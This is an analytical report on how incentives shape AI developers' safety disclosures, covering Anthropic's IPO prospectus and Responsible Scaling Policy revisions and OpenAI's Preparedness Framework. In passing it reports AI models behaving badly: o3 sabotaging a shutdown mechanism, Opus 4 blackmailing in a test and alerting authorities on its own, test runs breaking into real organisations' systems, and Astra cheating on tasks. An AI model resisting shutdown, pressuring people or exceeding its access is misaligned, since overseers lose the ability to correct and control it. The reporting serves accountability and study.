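| Break-ins by models | Autonomy can have unintended results, such as the recent cybersecurity incidents | Six of 141,006 test runs broke into real organisations' systems |
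| Failed safeguards | Safeguards may be circumvented, outdated or accidentally disabled | 133 million conversations with contractors ran with the bioweapon filters off |
| AI speeding up AI research | Anthropic "may imminently meet" its threshold | In August, "not yet by a factor of 2" |

CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports the blackmail warning, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports the reference to the cybersecurity incidents. Someone who read only the prospectus would learn that either behaviour was possible but not how often it had occurred in tests.

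NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* summarises the warning about safeguards, which is more awkward because safeguards had already been off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* also describes an access path that stayed open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, the path included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the classifiers that block dangerous biological content. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, and nobody took model weights or customer data.

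American courts have sometimes objected when a company describes something that has already happened as a future possibility. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders pursue such a claim against Alphabet, Google's parent, over a privacy flaw. It would be much harder to argue that Anthropic had hidden its lapses, because it had already published them in a risk report.

On AI research, the prospectus was less reassuring than the August risk report. Anthropic may have become more candid because it now faced legal liability, but its models had also had more than three months to improve since the date the risk report covers, so the comparison cannot show that liability was the cause.

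Legal liability also encourages companies to warn about every possible danger, because a company that has disclosed a danger in advance is better placed if investors later sue. Jay Ritter, an expert on share sales at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks. A long list of risks is therefore weaker evidence than an unflattering test result in a system card.

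thezvi, who read the filing closely, thinks Anthropic still played down the danger. He found that it mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated the problem of making models behave as intended mostly as an ordinary business matter. He also learned something from it that safety documents rarely discuss. By his reading, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this.

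In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that the prospectus contains little about the risks to everyone else. Securities law requires a company to disclose what matters to someone buying its shares. The company might not have to disclose a danger that would fall mostly on the public if investors did not expect it to affect the company's value.

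Filing a prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission does not mean that an official has checked its contents. The cover states that the Commission has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus" and that claiming otherwise is a crime. Commission staff can ask a company to clarify or add information, but they do not rerun the company's safety tests.

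## How incentives shape what safety documents say

Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus was less reassuring about AI speeding up AI research than its August risk report. The company's models had improved in the meantime, but it also had different incentives when writing each document. Investors can sue if a prospectus leaves out a danger, while customers who read about the danger in a risk report may buy from someone else. A developer can therefore have reason to play down a risk in a risk report and stress it in a prospectus.

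### Five incentives and the bias each predicts

| Incentive | What it should lead a developer to do | Signs of an effect |
|---|---|---|
| Sales and share price | Play down faults, but advertise dangers that imply skill | OpenAI announced Astra's record capability and its cyber danger together |
| Secrecy from rivals | Leave out methods and the causes of progress | Anthropic gave this reason for redacting METR's assessment |
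| Legal liability | Warn investors broadly and promise regulators little | 93 pages of risks in Anthropic's prospectus; separate documents for legal duties |
| Influence over regulation | Stress danger to win a law, or good conduct to avoid one | Anthropic hoped to use its thresholds to argue for government action |
| Cost of admitting that a model has crossed a threshold | Judge that the model falls short, or change the threshold | Anthropic acknowledged the incentive; both companies rewrote rules that were close to applying |

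Because these incentives conflict, a critic can use them to explain almost anything a developer says about its model. The critic can dismiss a warning that the model is dangerous as advertising or lobbying, and a claim that it is safe as an attempt to protect sales. To show that an incentive affected a document, the critic needs separate evidence, such as an admission by the company or a change that the other incentives would not explain.

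Users show little sign of rewarding good safety documents. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face. Nearly all had a model card, and about three-quarters of the cards had safety-specific fields. But a model's popularity explained less than 1% of the variation in how many safety and governance terms its card contained. The developer's identity mattered much more: Meta and Google used more of these terms than Alibaba's Qwen team. Counting keywords is a crude measure, and businesses that pay for a model may care more about its safety documents than people who download one for free.

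Secrecy can backfire, as it did in June 2026 when Anthropic covertly limited how far customers could use its new model, Claude Fable 5, for AI research. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company reversed the policy a day after the model's release, when researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". Anthropic may have wanted to slow its competitors or a kind of research it considers risky. It had filed confidentially for its share sale just over a week before the release, but that timing doesn't show that investors influenced the policy or its reversal.

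Legal liability may explain why OpenAI and Anthropic each have two frameworks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond the law, while its Frontier Governance Framework addresses legal requirements. California can punish a large developer for a false statement about whether it follows its framework, so a company has reason to keep its most ambitious promises out of the document it writes for regulators. This motive is inferred from the law and has not been documented.

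Anthropic wanted to influence regulation and acknowledged hoping that a crossed threshold would help it urge governments to act. This gave it a motive to declare thresholds crossed, but doing so could also have forced it to adopt expensive safeguards or stop work. In practice, it mostly reported that it was unsure whether a threshold had been crossed.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic used to describe its Responsible Scaling Policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protections (quoted by GovAI). The policy grouped protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter levels for more capable models. Anthropic wrote in the original policy that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's safety work fell behind (quoted by PC Gamer).

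At first, Anthropic's promise allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, it could also do so if a competitor had crossed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic put this exception in a footnote. GovAI found that many readers thought the promise was binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them.

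In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic removed the language that implied a pause. It kept its existing protections, known as ASL-3, but moved stricter ones, such as security strong enough to stop a foreign state from stealing its models, to a list of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic previously planned for strict protections that it could relax if its rivals were laxer, but it now plans for weaker ones that it will strengthen if its rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

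Anthropic's main reason was that a company that pauses alone will fall behind less careful ones. It also argued that no company could meet the highest requirements by itself, citing a report by the research organisation RAND that called the strongest level of security "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

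Another of Anthropic's reasons for changing its policy concerned honesty. GovAI explains that crossing a higher threshold could have triggered a pause, so the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that it had crossed one. This is unusually direct evidence that the consequences of an admission can influence a risk assessment, although the argument also helped Anthropic justify a change it wanted. The evidence does not show that Anthropic ever misjudged a model to avoid a pause.

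Critics read the change as a retreat. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi wrote that the company was "basically giving up on hard commitments" and would now release a model whenever it found its own arguments reasonable. He still thought breaking the commitments openly was more honest than breaking them silently later. GovAI worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. It also noted that if only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation.

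The rewrite was the largest of several revisions. Anthropic published eight versions of the policy between September 2023 and May 2026, and some of the changes affected rules that it had just broken or was about to face:

| Date | The situation | What Anthropic changed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | It had finished its latest tests three days after the three-month deadline | It extended the interval to six months |
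| 14 May 2025 | Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 | It excluded sophisticated insiders from the thieves that ASL-3 security had to stop |
| 24 February 2026 | Two weeks earlier it had said that one AI research threshold was increasingly hard to rule out | It dropped that threshold and kept a more demanding one |
| 2 April 2026 | Readers were unsure what "doubling the rate of progress" meant | It specified progress in AI capabilities, not the productivity of its researchers |

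In February, Anthropic dropped a threshold that a model would have crossed if it could do all the work of an entry-level researcher. If a model had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to make a detailed case that it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing harmful aims. The April clarification matters because progress also depends on things like computing power for experiments, so researchers' productivity could double long before progress did.

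The public record shows these dates but not Anthropic's motives. Anthropic said it had extended the testing interval to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests, and it called the change to ASL-3 minor. It also volunteered that it had missed the deadline. In February it published a sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, although it had concluded that the model did not cross the threshold. A company trying only to avoid scrutiny would probably not have made either disclosure.

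Anthropic also applied ASL-3 protections to Opus 4 without being sure that the lower level was inadequate, according to Fortune (2025). It could have used that doubt to avoid the extra work, so the burden that follows from an admission does not always decide the matter. But Anthropic was able to meet ASL-3, whereas it doubted that it could ever meet some of the later requirements alone.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

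In April 2025 OpenAI added a similar exception to its Preparedness Framework, writing that "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It set four conditions: it would confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective.

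The argument for the clause is that holding back a model achieves less once attackers can use an equally dangerous one. Suppose a rival's model has created a 10% chance of a catastrophe, and releasing OpenAI's better-protected model would raise it to 10.5%. OpenAI might reasonably consider that increase small. But if five developers each reasoned the same way and added half a percentage point, the risk would rise to about 12.5%.

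OpenAI would also have to compare its safeguards with those of a competitor that chooses what to publish. When xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, outsiders could not tell how well xAI had protected the model. One company's missing documents could therefore give another grounds to relax its own rules.

Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when OpenAI published it, as did the decision to stop requiring tests of whether models could spread disinformation. The analysis *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". It also noted that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to models at the Critical level. The Decoder noted that the new framework followed reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews. It also noted that OpenAI planned to publish its reports on capabilities and safeguards with each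 new model. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card that month.

In the April 2025 text, OpenAI also promised to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. This promise seems to have influenced the company in August 2026, when it thought Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks, kept its largest planned training run on hold, and suspended many Astra projects until they met a tougher security standard. It also introduced new monitoring, which had a computing overhead of about 20%, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). But OpenAI was responding to the Hugging Face break-in at the same time, so the framework may not have been the main cause of these measures.

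That month OpenAI also began to rewrite the framework. According to the Free Press Journal, it said its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that it had mostly set in 2023. A company learns the most about a rule when it first has to apply it, which is also when it has the most to gain from weakening it. In November OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes how it contains, tests and monitors models from training to release. The rewritten framework may not keep the clause about rivals, so anyone who quotes the clause should give the date of the version they used.

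### What a promise is worth if its author can rewrite it

Even a promise that a company can change records what the company thought necessary at the time, so outsiders can notice when it lowers its standards and ask why. Anthropic makes this easier by keeping a public log of its revisions and marking the changes in the text for several of them.

Weakening a published promise is also embarrassing for a company. Suppose the lost trust would cost it $500 million. The company would have a financial reason to keep the promise if doing so meant a delay that cost $100 million, but to rewrite it if the delay cost $5 billion. Promises are therefore least reliable when a model is both dangerous and very valuable, which is when readers most need the company to keep them.

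Anthropic's record fits this pattern. It kept the protections it could introduce at reasonable cost and dropped the promise that might have forced it to stop. OpenAI's pauses in August 2026 were costly, but the company resumed and released Astra within weeks.

Developers could make their promises more informative by giving several months' notice of any change, or by applying the old rules to every model already in training. Either step would make it harder for them to change a rule because of the model it was about to affect. But a company would also have to follow a bad rule for longer.

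### The price of candour

Developers can suffer for publishing bad results, as Anthropic did with the Claude Opus 4 system card. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) was typical of the coverage. Neither its headline nor its opening sentence mentioned that the blackmail took place in a test, which was set in an invented company and designed to force a difficult choice.

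Anthropic faced a separate backlash over another test, in which Opus 4 alerted the authorities when it concluded that someone was using it unethically. People on social media complained about its "ratting behavior". Some said such results made users distrust the model and Anthropic. Goldman (2025), in *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, defended the company's openness but worried that other developers would disclose less to avoid the same treatment.

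The backlash is documented, but not its effect on other developers. Before it began, Google had already published its Gemini 2.5 Pro report late, and OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a card. xAI released Grok 4 without a card two months after the backlash, but nothing shows that it was reacting to Anthropic's experience. Anthropic went on to publish longer and more detailed reports. Its large revenue since then suggests that the headlines did not drive away most customers.

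Developers that keep quiet about a problem also run a risk, because outsiders may discover it. Fortune reported that in the same week as the Opus 4 headlines, the research firm Palisade announced that OpenAI's o3 model had sabotaged a shutdown mechanism, even when told to allow the shutdown. If disclosing a problem would certainly cost a company $10 million, and concealing it would cost $40 million only if someone discovered it, concealment would be cheaper on average whenever the chance of discovery was below 25%. Outside testing raises that chance, but only for models that outsiders can use.

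Press coverage could also do more to distinguish a developer that found a fault from one that did not look for one. Fortune quoted the AI researcher Nathan Lambert as saying that the people who need these details are specialists like him and "a minority in the world". Most other people learn of the results from headlines.

### When greater ability looks like greater safety

A developer can also respond to these pressures by publishing safety results that are almost bound to improve. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) defines its title term as misrepresenting capability improvements as safety advances. Ren and colleagues combined dozens of models' scores on general tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single measure of capability, then checked how closely the models' scores on various safety tests followed that measure.

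Scores on many safety tests closely followed models' general capability. One such test was TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Suppose a new model repeats 10% of them and its predecessor repeated 20%. Users benefit from the improvement, but if any model with that much general knowledge would have done as well, the result is little evidence of the developer's safety work. It is also no reason to expect the new model to be less deceptive.

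Ren and colleagues examined the safety tests, not the motives of the people who publish the scores, so their study does not show that developers set out to mislead anyone. Scores on some of the tests did not rise with capability, and a test whose scores do rise can still measure something important.

OpenAI found that Astra drew half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. OpenAI may have trained it to behave better. Astra may also have cheated less because it is more capable and so gets stuck less often. Comparing the two models on tasks that are equally hard for each would help to separate these explanations.

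### Conflicts of interest outside the companies

Evaluators who check developers' claims have interests of their own. They depend on developers for access, and METR and Redwood Research admitted that this affected how they wrote their report on the Hugging Face break-in. Earlier evaluators said much less about such pressures. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports, and all seven from METR, Apollo Research or the UK's AI Security Institute got zero for explaining how the developer or client had chosen and paid the evaluators. Those reports date from before March 2025, and METR has since published much more about its terms.

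Employees who own shares gain when outsiders think well of the company, so their reassurances deserve somewhat less weight. An employee with $5 million in shares would lose $500,000 if bad news cut the price by 10%. For the same reason, an employee's warning usually deserves more weight, unless it also makes the company's models sound powerful. Former employees may have sold their shares or joined a competitor, which changes the direction of their bias.

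Journalists need exclusive stories, and a company that gives a reporter one can give the next to a competitor. OpenAI told Axios first that Astra might have reached the Critical level, but this does not show that Axios covered the company gently in return. Axios later published the fears of employees at OpenAI and Anthropic. Reporters also compete for readers, which favours alarming headlines over details of test conditions.

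Transformer disclosed two potential conflicts of interest in its article calling for more transparency. The author's partner worked at Google DeepMind, and the publication's main funder, Open Philanthropy, employed Ajeya Cotra, whom the article quoted as an expert. These disclosures let readers look for signs of bias. The article criticised Google's handling of Gemini 2.5 Pro, so there is little sign that the author was protecting the company.

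Governments have a motive to publicise the dangers of foreign models and keep quiet about the dangers of models made by their own companies. Anthropic complained in February 2026 that policymakers had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth, but it was explaining why it had dropped one of its own promises. Outsiders would struggle to show that a government had suppressed a safety finding to help its industry, because they rarely learn what officials decided not to publish. If Chinese officials were behind Z.ai's removal of its list of software flaws, they may have wanted to protect the country's reputation or to keep the flaws from attackers.
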